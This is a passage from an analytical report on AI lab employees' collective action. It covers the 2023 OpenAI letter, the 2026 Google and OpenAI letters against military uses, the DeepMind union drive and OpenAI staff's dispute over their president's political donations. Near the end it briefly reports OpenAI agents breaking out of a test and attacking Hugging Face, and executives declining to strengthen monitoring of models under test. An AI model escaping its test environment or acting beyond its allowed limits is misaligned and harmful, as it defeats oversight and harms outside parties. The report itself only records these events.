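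The signers partly created the fear of collapse themselves. Only a handful of people had resigned by Friday night, and OpenAI could have survived that, but not the departure of 700 people. Each new name on the letter made a mass departure look more likely to everyone who had not yet signed. An employee who was willing to work under Shear on Monday morning might reasonably have concluded by the afternoon that the company would soon collapse. Fear of collapse therefore explains why the number of signers grew much better than it explains why the first few hundred signed.

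### How cheap Microsoft made the threat

Signing cost little, because nobody had to hand in notice and staff had Microsoft's promise of jobs to fall back on.

Leaving might have cost employees much more. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees a few weeks later, and the technology site Wccftech summarized the interviews. Microsoft had agreed to hire everyone at the same pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate people for the equity they gave up. A current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) draws on the same interviews, so the two articles are not independent sources.

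If most signers saw the threat as a bluff, their signatures reveal much less about what they valued than actual resignations would have.

The same interviews contain a rare hint that speed itself mattered to staff. The employee who said nobody wanted to join Microsoft called it the slowest of the major technology companies and thought OpenAI was the opposite. This was probably a complaint about bureaucracy, which people who want careful safety testing also dislike, but it would be an odd complaint from someone who thought OpenAI was moving too fast.

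### Who held back

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who refused, also said he had felt pressured. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected to the terms and wanted more assurance that the new board would be independent. The signers asked for two new independent directors, but that would not have guaranteed an independent board if Altman and Brockman both returned.

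Safety researchers were noticeably underrepresented in a leaked copy of the letter with 702 names. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had published a paper on using one language model to explain the inner workings of another, and nine of its ten authors still worked there in November. Five of the nine were on the list, or 56 percent, compared with 91 percent of all staff. If each of the nine had independently had a 91 percent chance of signing, the chance of four or more being absent would have been about 1 in 190.

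That calculation overstates the case somewhat. Observers picked out this group because it looked unusual, and people who work closely together tend to decide together. The document staff were signing also kept crashing, and as many as 45 of the 68 employees whose names were missing had signed by the final count. But the pattern is hard to dismiss completely, because if attitudes to safety had not affected who signed, safety researchers should have signed at about the same rate as everyone else.

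The safety staff who can be identified were divided:

- Sutskever and Campbell signed and later said they had wanted to keep OpenAI from falling apart. John Schulman, a co-founder who took charge of the Superalignment team's work in May 2024, signed too.
- Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, was not among the 702. He posted during the crisis that the board should resign. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", Fortune (2024) reported.
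- Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, was also missing. He later helped organize a group of whistleblowers and said OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

Not signing did not always mean siding with the board. Leike and Aschenbrenner left their names off even though both thought the directors should go. Their later actions suggest they lacked confidence in the people who would then be in charge.

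The 68 people who had not signed when the list reached 702 names were also more likely to leave. By an informal count in September 2024, at least 19 of them (28 percent) had left, compared with at least 24 of the first 505 signers (5 percent). The count is incomplete, and some of the 68 may have been away that weekend, but the gap is large enough that the missing names probably reflect real discontent.

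### If the board had published a safety reason

At the trial, Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert they had hired, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If the directors had been able to prove something of this kind and had published the proof on the day they dismissed Altman in November 2023, the seven explanations would lead to different predictions about the letter.

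| Why staff signed | What they would do if the board documented a safety breach |
|---|---|
| The tender offer | Sign at nearly the same rate, because the sale is still in danger |
| Loyalty to Altman, or fear of him | Mostly sign, and dispute the evidence |
| No explanation for the dismissal | Sign in far smaller numbers |
| Fear of collapse | Sign if colleagues are leaving; otherwise wait |
| Belief that the mission needs the company | Divide over whether the breach or a move to Microsoft is the greater danger |
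| Microsoft's offer | Sign if the offer stands, though Microsoft might hesitate to hire Altman |
| Pressure from colleagues | Follow whichever side senior staff take first |

Most of these predictions depend on what executives and Microsoft would have done. In November 2023 almost the whole leadership backed Altman. If Murati had stood by the screenshots she had supplied and stayed on as chief executive, employees worried about collapse could have kept the company together by supporting her, and those who felt pressure would have felt it from both sides. So a published reason might have mattered more by influencing a few managers than by persuading 700 employees individually.

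### How far the letter should change anyone's mind

The letter that 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed is weak evidence about whether they favored speed or safety, because it was likely either way. Suppose it had a 0.95 chance of appearing if most staff favored speed, and a 0.80 chance if most favored safety but put the company's survival first. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high because a threat to the company's existence would lead both kinds of employee to sign. With these numbers, the letter is only about 1.2 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

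Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now put the probability that staff favored speed at

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

The letter has moved the estimate from 50 percent to 54. Someone who started at 30 percent would end at 34.

The two probabilities apply to the letter as a whole, not to each employee, because employees were watching one another sign and their decisions were not independent. Once the first few hundred names were public, the rest were likely to sign regardless of their views on safety. If the probabilities applied to each employee separately, the second hypothesis would predict about 616 signatures out of 770, and the actual 747 would almost rule it out.

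The result depends heavily on the 0.80. Readers who think safety-minded staff would have been less willing to sign can put in their own figure:

| Chance of such a letter if staff favored safety but put survival first | Probability that staff favored speed, starting from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 90% |

A reader can be 90 percent confident that the letter expressed a preference for speed only if they believe safety-minded staff would almost never have signed it. That is hard to believe given the examples of Campbell and Sutskever.

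The lack of a near-unanimous letter would have been more informative than the letter was. On the original figures, it had a 5 percent chance of happening if staff favored speed and a 20 percent chance if they favored safety, so it would have cut the probability that they favored speed from 50 percent to 20 percent.

If the board had documented a safety breach, whether nearly all staff signed the letter would have been evidence of whether they favored speed or safety. Suppose the chance of a near-unanimous letter in that case was 85 percent if staff favored speed and 30 percent if they favored safety. Such a letter would raise the estimated probability that staff favored speed from 50 percent to 74 percent, and the lack of one would lower it to 18 percent.

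Other observations could also have separated the two hypotheses:

- A secret ballot, which would have removed the fear of Altman and of colleagues.
- A choice between Altman and another chief executive who could keep the staff, the Microsoft partnership and the tender offer intact. Staff who cared most about survival would have accepted either.
- The signatures broken down by team and by the value of each person's vested shares.
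- What staff asked for once the company was out of danger.

### The case that staff did choose growth

Some evidence on the last of these points favors the view that the letter expressed a preference for growth. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and Leike left. Staff had organized within days to save their chief executive, but they wrote no comparable letter to save the team responsible for controlling future systems. If the chance of this silence was 0.95 if staff favored speed and 0.60 if they favored safety, the estimated probability that they favored speed rises from 54 percent to 65 percent. The 0.60 figure has to be fairly high because a protest in May would have meant opposing management, whereas nearly all the managers had signed the November letter.

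People who see the letter as a choice for growth can also object to the second hypothesis. If employees favor safety only when the company's survival is not at stake, they may never act on that preference, because almost any serious safety measure at a frontier lab can be described as a threat to survival. A delayed model lets a competitor get ahead, and then investors lose confidence and researchers leave. On this view, the difference between the hypotheses hardly matters, since both kinds of employee will side with the chief executive in any real dispute.

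The signers' conduct gives this argument some support. OpenAI's employees had accepted that the charter came before their own financial interests, yet they treated Toner's remark about the company's collapse as grounds for removing her. They also did not ask for a director with safety expertise or a protected budget for safety research, though they had enough leverage to get either as a condition of their return.

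The argument is convincing as a prediction about fights over who runs a lab. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive should expect most staff to oppose it, including many who worry about safety, unless it can publish its reasons and keep senior managers on its side.

The argument is weaker for safety measures that do not endanger the company, such as outside testing or a slowdown that binds every lab. Staff who put the company's survival first could support these measures, while staff who simply want speed would resist anything that delayed the next model. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees did not get to choose whether to support such measures.

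## Google and OpenAI staff against military uses, 2026

Early in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI could ask for restrictions that would lose their employers some business without threatening the companies' existence. In February and March, employees of both companies signed a joint letter against two military uses of AI. More than 600 Google employees signed another letter in April, against all classified work, and in May staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognize two unions. Each time they wanted tighter limits than management would accept, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had sided with their executives. But the limits they asked for were almost entirely on what customers could do with the models, rather than on how fast the companies built them.

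### Anthropic's refusal

The campaigns began with a dispute at Anthropic. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on guarantees that the military would not use them for mass surveillance inside the United States or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Lovely, the government had previously used that label only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and all defense contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic challenged the label in court.

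Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked memo to staff that a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him because the department can legally buy private data on US citizens, including records of their movements. AI could turn that data into profiles of people's habits and loyalties. He wrote that near the end of the talks, the department offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered the use he worried about most.

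Anthropic's management set these limits, and its employees seem to have had influence mainly afterwards. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. She does not describe how, so it is hard to judge whether they blocked a compromise or only made it more awkward.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

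The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together and keep refusing permission to use their models "for domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Anthropic had set the same two limits.

The signers thought the government was playing the companies off against one another. A company that expects its rivals to accept the Pentagon's terms has less reason to refuse them, because it would lose the contract and the military would get the technology anyway. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The reasoning is sound but limited, because the letter could only show each company what its rival's employees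 thought. Google's executives needed to know what OpenAI's executives would do, and the signatures could not guarantee that.

More than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half had given their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Lovely later counted nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

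The signers were a small share of each workforce. Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people, so 1,000 signatures are less than 1 percent of its staff, although many of those employees do not work on AI. In November 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. A hundred signatures would have been 13 percent of the staff at that time, and the company has grown a great deal since.

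Some employees went further than the joint letter. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes another letter, published by a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. In March, employees of rival labs filed a brief supporting Anthropic's court case, signing in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

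OpenAI signed its own military agreement on 28 February instead of holding out with Anthropic, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, when the letter had 573 signatures from Google and only 93 from OpenAI. The signers had hoped that each company would refuse because the other was refusing, but OpenAI accepted within about a day of the letter's appearance, while Google kept negotiating.

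### The letter on classified work

By late April, Google was close to a deal that would put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified systems. On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject it. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signers came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The figures came from the organizers. The signers made up under half a percent of the whole company, but SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports that most of them worked with Google's AI systems, so they were a larger share of the relevant staff.

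The April signers made a much broader demand than the February joint letter, which had ruled out only two Pentagon uses. They wanted Google to "reject any classified workloads" (Bonifield, *Over 600 Google employees urge CEO Sundar Pichai to reject classified Pentagon*). They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but wrote that their concern "extends beyond" these (Euronews, *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*, 2026).

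They asked Google to refuse classified military work because they doubted that it could enforce narrower limits. Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains that Google cannot monitor how customers use its models on such a network, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits in the contract. The signers wrote that harmful uses might then occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

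Google went ahead with the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Miller (2026) reports in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, was defending the contract by Tuesday, the day after the letter became public. Lovely lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as also having reached deals for classified use. Anthropic was the only major lab to have refused such terms.

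The February signers may have got part of what they wanted on paper. Google says its agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and the autonomous selection of targets without proper human control, according to a BBC report relayed by the Ukrainian news site Главком in *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. That wording is close to the two limits in the joint letter. Staff pressure may have helped to get it into the contract, though Google could also have wanted it for legal or public relations reasons. The wording does not address the April signers' objection, which was solely that Google could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping its word.

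Google had been more responsive in 2018, when it announced after staff protests that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. But in 2024, Lovely notes, it fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is also suing, claiming the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes his account, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report. A Google employee who signed in April therefore risked more than an OpenAI employee who signed in November 2023 with the backing of nearly every manager. The low counts may partly reflect that risk and so understate how many people agreed.

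The 2018 victory also achieved less than it seemed to. Staff kept Google out of Maven for some years, but Palantir took over the contract, and the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models in classified settings through Maven.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

On 5 May, after two unsuccessful letters, some DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their joint representatives. Only CWU members had voted on this, though many news reports described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionize. According to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), 98 percent of the union's DeepMind members were in favor. Middle East Eye puts the number of workers at "hundreds", which could mean anything from about a fifth of the London office to most of it. DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that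 there had been no vote among employees generally.

The unions have not yet won recognition. On 20 May Google declined to recognize them voluntarily, but agreed to talks through the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service (Acas), a public body that mediates labor disputes. The talks were expected to lead to a formal ballot later in the year, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. The ballot had still not taken place by 1 December, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The unions will represent the whole London office if more employees vote yes than no. Steinhorn puts the office at 1,200 people, while Fortune put it at around 1,000 in May.

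A different union, Prospect, announced an agreement with Google in November (Kelly 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement allows Prospect to talk to Google's employees across the UK about joining, but does not give it the right to bargain for them. It does not affect the DeepMind ballot.

DeepMind's organizers have four main demands:

- Google should stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI.
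- It should restore its 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed this from its website in February 2025.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Individual employees should have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Some of this would return DeepMind to promises Google made when it bought the company in 2014. Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders turned down a higher offer from Facebook, and that Google agreed to keep their technology away from militaries and to put any artificial general intelligence under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. Staff now want a union to back the promises because the founders had theirs in a contract and still could not make them last.

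Recognition alone would give the unions little power over these questions. The formal request covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside it. Steinhorn says DeepMind makes the same legal argument to its staff. A ban on military customers is business strategy. The right to refuse work has the best chance of fitting into an ordinary agreement, because it concerns what an employer can require of an individual employee.

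If Google refuses, the organizers have said they may protest or hold "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates to Gemini so that management would not notice the work they were holding back. The tactic suits researchers because a manager would struggle to prove that they were withholding good ideas. But a hidden strike puts no pressure on an employer until the product suffers, which could take months. It is also legally risky, because British law generally protects strikers only when their union has held a ballot and given the employer notice, which would reveal the strike.

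There is little sign that staff have stopped work in protest on any scale. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who helped organize the union drive, used sick leave and vacation time to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon contract, which she called a personal sick-out. When she resigned in October, she said, "We should have gone on strike this year," according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She told Steinhorn that staff had a lot of leverage but that she was not claiming they were close to a strike.

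The coming ballot will be better evidence of what DeepMind's staff want than either letter, because it will include people who would never sign a petition. The result will still be hard to interpret, since a researcher might vote yes because she wants to keep Gemini out of weapons or because she expects automation to threaten her job. Some employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organize before the company could claim that AI can replace them.

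### Limits on use and limits on pace

Most of what staff asked for in 2026 would leave the speed of AI development unchanged.

| Demand | What it would restrict | Effect on pace if granted |
|---|---|---|
| No domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing (joint letter) | Two uses of existing and future models | None |
| No classified workloads (April letter) | One kind of government work | None, apart from some lost revenue |
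| No use by the US or Israeli military (DeepMind union) | Two customers | None, apart from some lost revenue |
| A commitment against weapons and unlawful surveillance (DeepMind union) | Certain products | None for general models |
| An independent ethics body (DeepMind union) | Depends on its powers | Could delay a model if it had authority over training or release |
| An individual right to refuse (DeepMind union) | Projects that employees object to | Could slow a project that many researchers refuse |

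The ethics body and the right to refuse are the two demands that could affect the pace of development, and much would depend on how Google and the unions drafted them. Steinhorn's sources want the right to refuse mainly to avoid work on automated killing and surveillance. But if the agreement allowed refusal "on moral grounds" without further limits, a researcher who thought the next Gemini was too dangerous to train could also refuse. One refusal would make little difference, but a model could be delayed if most of a specialist team refused.

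Anthropic's conduct shows that a lab can set strict limits on use while developing its models rapidly. It refused the Pentagon's terms while building Mythos, a model whose strong cyber capabilities, in Lovely's view, left the federal government more dependent on the company than ever. That dependence probably made it easier for Anthropic to hold out. An employee who opposes military uses mainly because of surveillance could reasonably want her lab to move faster and stay ahead of its competitors, because customers have to accept a company's terms when they cannot get its product elsewhere.

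The people who organize against military work do not always share the concerns of those who want to slow AI down. Liguori sees the danger in human decisions to deploy AI without clear limits, and thinks that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility. One of her former colleagues told Steinhorn that employees in the United States seem to worry more about the risk AI poses to humanity's survival than about military contracts. This is one person's impression from another country, but it suggests that a lab could have two groups of dissenting staff, and that management could satisfy one without conceding anything to the other.

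Still, the campaigns are evidence that some organized staff will push for caution, at least over how AI is used. They asked their employers to give up revenue, against management's wishes, and those at Google had seen colleagues lose their jobs for protesting. None of that was true of the staff who signed the letter that brought Altman back. The main weakness of the evidence is that the participants were volunteers from a much larger workforce, and a few hundred committed employees can write a letter at almost any large company, whatever the majority thinks.

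### What staff can change

Lovely expects staff to be able to sway a Pentagon contract, but not their employers' central aim of replacing human labor. Events in 2026 counted against the first part of this prediction. OpenAI and Google both signed Pentagon deals, and Lovely concedes that the letters were not enough to stop them. Staff influence over a Pentagon deal was clearest at Anthropic, where researchers were defending limits that their own chief executive had chosen.

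Lovely could fairly answer that staff at Google and OpenAI had not used their influence, since they made requests without attaching a threat. Google's executives had no reason in April 2026 to fear a mass departure like the one OpenAI's employees threatened in November 2023. Lovely also thinks a successful refusal at one company would set a precedent for others, which is plausible, but in February the precedent that mattered was OpenAI's acceptance.

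The second half of the prediction remains untested, because none of these campaigns asked a company to slow down. The July 2026 petition did ask for tools to slow AI development, but it was addressed to the government. The defeats over military work offer Lovely some indirect support. If Google would not give up classified contracts, a small part of its business, when 600 employees asked, it seems unlikely to delay its most important product for them.

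Staff may have more power over the pace of AI development than over military contracts, even though management would resist them harder on pace. Google needs researchers to train a better Gemini. But it can sell the Pentagon a model that already exists, and a DeepMind researcher who objects has no practical way to stop the sale.

The organizers of the research strike seem to understand this, since they would slow work on Gemini to win concessions on weapons. If Google gave in, the organizers would have no further reason to slow development, and work on the next model could resume at full speed.

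## OpenAI staff and their president's political donations, 2026

In the spring of 2026, some OpenAI employees objected to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, and had promised another $25 million. The employees pressed OpenAI to distance itself from the fund, and a few donated to a rival fund. In June, Brockman told employees that he had no plans to give more.

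Staff wanted tighter regulation, and they got more of what they wanted here than in the campaigns against military work. But there is evidence of only a small number taking part.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the network would spend $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the founders copied a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. One affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI runs advertisements without having to name its donors.

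Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The fund says it supports a national regulatory framework, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favor of AI did not mean being against regulation. The fund's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. It spent about $8.2 million against his campaign for Congress, and he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

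Greg and Anna Brockman gave the fund $12.5 million each in 2025. The fund said in February that their second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it had not come by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The couple's political giving totaled $50 million, according to Mission Local, but that figure includes donations to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

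### The May meeting and the June statement

Employees complained to OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its dealings with governments, about the company's links with the fund and some of its own lobbying. One employee described a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the fund (Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

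Lehane was part of the problem because he had advised on creating the fund. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe he chose one of the fund's two leaders. When asked, neither OpenAI nor the fund denied this. OpenAI says he is not currently involved with the fund.

OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not direct Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and criticized astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

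Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the fund. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress. They evidently worried that lawmakers assumed OpenAI, and by extension its staff, shared the fund's views.

The statement may have been incomplete. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been using the company's name for its president's donation, which was the confusion staff were complaining about.

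Staff also argued about the donations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Lovely (2026) obtained some of the messages for *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of his report, employees warned management that the fund was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic.

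Ten days after the public statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the fund kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, and it became widely known only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

### Did staff change his mind?

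Brockman's message is the best evidence that staff complaints led him to stop donating, since he expressed regret partly because staff had been distracted. But he was writing to the people who had complained, so he would have had good reason to acknowledge their feelings even if something else had made him stop.

The dates also leave it unclear whether staff pressure delayed the second gift. It was already late at the end of March, before the May meeting and any of the reported Slack messages. Staff may have complained earlier, or Brockman may have had his own doubts. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending decisions.

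Pressure also came from outside OpenAI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives with making the fund toxic, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had pledged to similar groups, most of it in July and August, and would not explain why (The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026)). AI money was becoming a political liability by then, so an executive could have wanted to withdraw without prompting from staff.

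Most likely, Brockman was already hesitating and the complaints helped him decide. Lovely says in his headline that employees "forced" Brockman to back down, which is stronger than the evidence allows.

The decision did not hurt the fund much. It had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans. The dispute did not weaken Brockman at OpenAI either. By August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

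### What the employees' donations show

In July, WIRED reported that current OpenAI employees had donated to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier labs. Fearn puts the total at more than $215,000 from seven people. The group describes itself as a populist effort with support from technology workers and labor unions.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing the social harms of AI, gave $200,000 of the $215,000, or about 93 percent. His gift was more than a quarter of what Guardrails Alliance had raised by the end of June. He told WIRED he had become concerned that his research would be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

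| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Guardrails Alliance | $200,000 |
| Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe | Guardrails Alliance | $5,000 each |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $200,000 |
| People listing OpenAI as their employer | The campaigns of Bores and two other candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 |

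The donations are good evidence of what these seven people want. They gave thousands of dollars, and those whose names became public were openly opposing their company's president.

These donations are very weak evidence about everyone else's views. Seven people would have been less than 1 percent of OpenAI's staff even in November 2023. The four named donors all work on safety or on the social effects of AI, so they are the employees one would most expect to want tighter rules. The dollar total is an even weaker measure of opinion, because without one wealthy researcher's gift it would have been about $15,000.

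The donations to candidates suggest a somewhat larger group. Cerón Uribe gave $28,000 of the $220,000 that the three campaigns received. If nobody else gave more than he did, at least seven other people contributed, and probably more, since few people give that much. Some of them may also have given to Guardrails Alliance. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First, another super PAC that favors safeguards, but does not state OpenAI's share.

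Mission Local found that none of Brockman's employees matched his donations and that they gave instead to groups that favor regulation. Few of them may have agreed with him, but those who did had little reason to donate, since he had already given more than 100 times as much as all seven Guardrails donors combined. Donation records also leave out many researchers on visas, because federal law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving.

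### The bills in Illinois and California

OpenAI's own positions on legislation changed during the same months. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, the company dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill that Transformer considers much stronger. It later gave last-minute support to a California bill on independent audits of AI companies.

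Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology and how fast the capabilities were advancing.

The company's explanation does not fit the Illinois case very well. OpenAI went from supporting a liability shield to endorsing a stricter bill within weeks, and its models are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the reversal. Criticism can change a company's position that quickly, though some of it probably came from outside the company.

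In California the company's explanation is more plausible. The legislative session runs to the end of August, so a last-minute endorsement probably came after July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack would have given executives a reason to reconsider independent audits even if no employee had complained. The two explanations also overlap, because researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do, and executives depend on them to interpret it.

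Executives also had commercial reasons, because a company that expects regulation has an interest in shaping it. Curi's sources close to the companies said that leaders had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make it as favorable as possible. Lehane promoted "reverse federalism", in which state laws become the model for a federal one, and OpenAI suggested SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as models.

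Leading the Future's behavior supports this commercial explanation. Its affiliate Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, when the bill had already passed. The super PAC itself endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who co-wrote it. The group had no safety researchers to placate and still supported these laws, so OpenAI might also have supported them without pressure from its staff.

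It is therefore reasonable to think that employees influenced the Illinois decision, but the evidence is weaker for California. In both states they asked for checks on AI companies, but neither a transparency law nor an audit requirement limits how fast a lab can develop its models. An audit could delay a release if the auditor had the power to block it, but most of the effect on speed would be indirect.

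One source close to the Trump administration thought the researchers' influence was much greater, telling Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company was no longer leading on policy. This testimony is useful because the source clearly disliked the result and had no wish to flatter the researchers. But someone frustrated with OpenAI's new positions might find it easier to blame dissident staff than to accept that the executives had changed their minds. A White House official gave Curi the opposite impression, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to a voluntary safety accord the company had just signed with the president.

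### A small group with limited reach

Curi attributes the changes to a "small cadre" of elite researchers. She thinks some of them have become almost as influential in the debate over AI safety and regulation as the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-paid have packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. A lab that can't easily replace a few dozen researchers may listen to them even if thousands of other employees disagree.

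The dispute was very different from the letter of November 2023. In 2026 a few employees opposed a senior executive, and most of their colleagues took no visible part. Nobody has published a count of those who attended the May meeting or complained on Slack. The majority may have agreed with the critics, or not cared about campaign finance, or preferred Brockman's politics and seen no need to say so. Roon, a popular pseudonymous account belonging to an OpenAI employee, defended the company but not the fund, saying it was a mistake to equate the fund with OpenAI's global affairs team, according to Obsolete.

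The critics also had less success when safety conflicted with a release date. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and added no security measures (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

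The two employees made their request in two private emails, and executives might have responded differently to fifty researchers complaining in public. But the two were also asking for a bigger concession, since better monitoring might have delayed a model. In the donations dispute, OpenAI could disown Leading the Future with a blog post, and Brockman saved $25 million by giving in.

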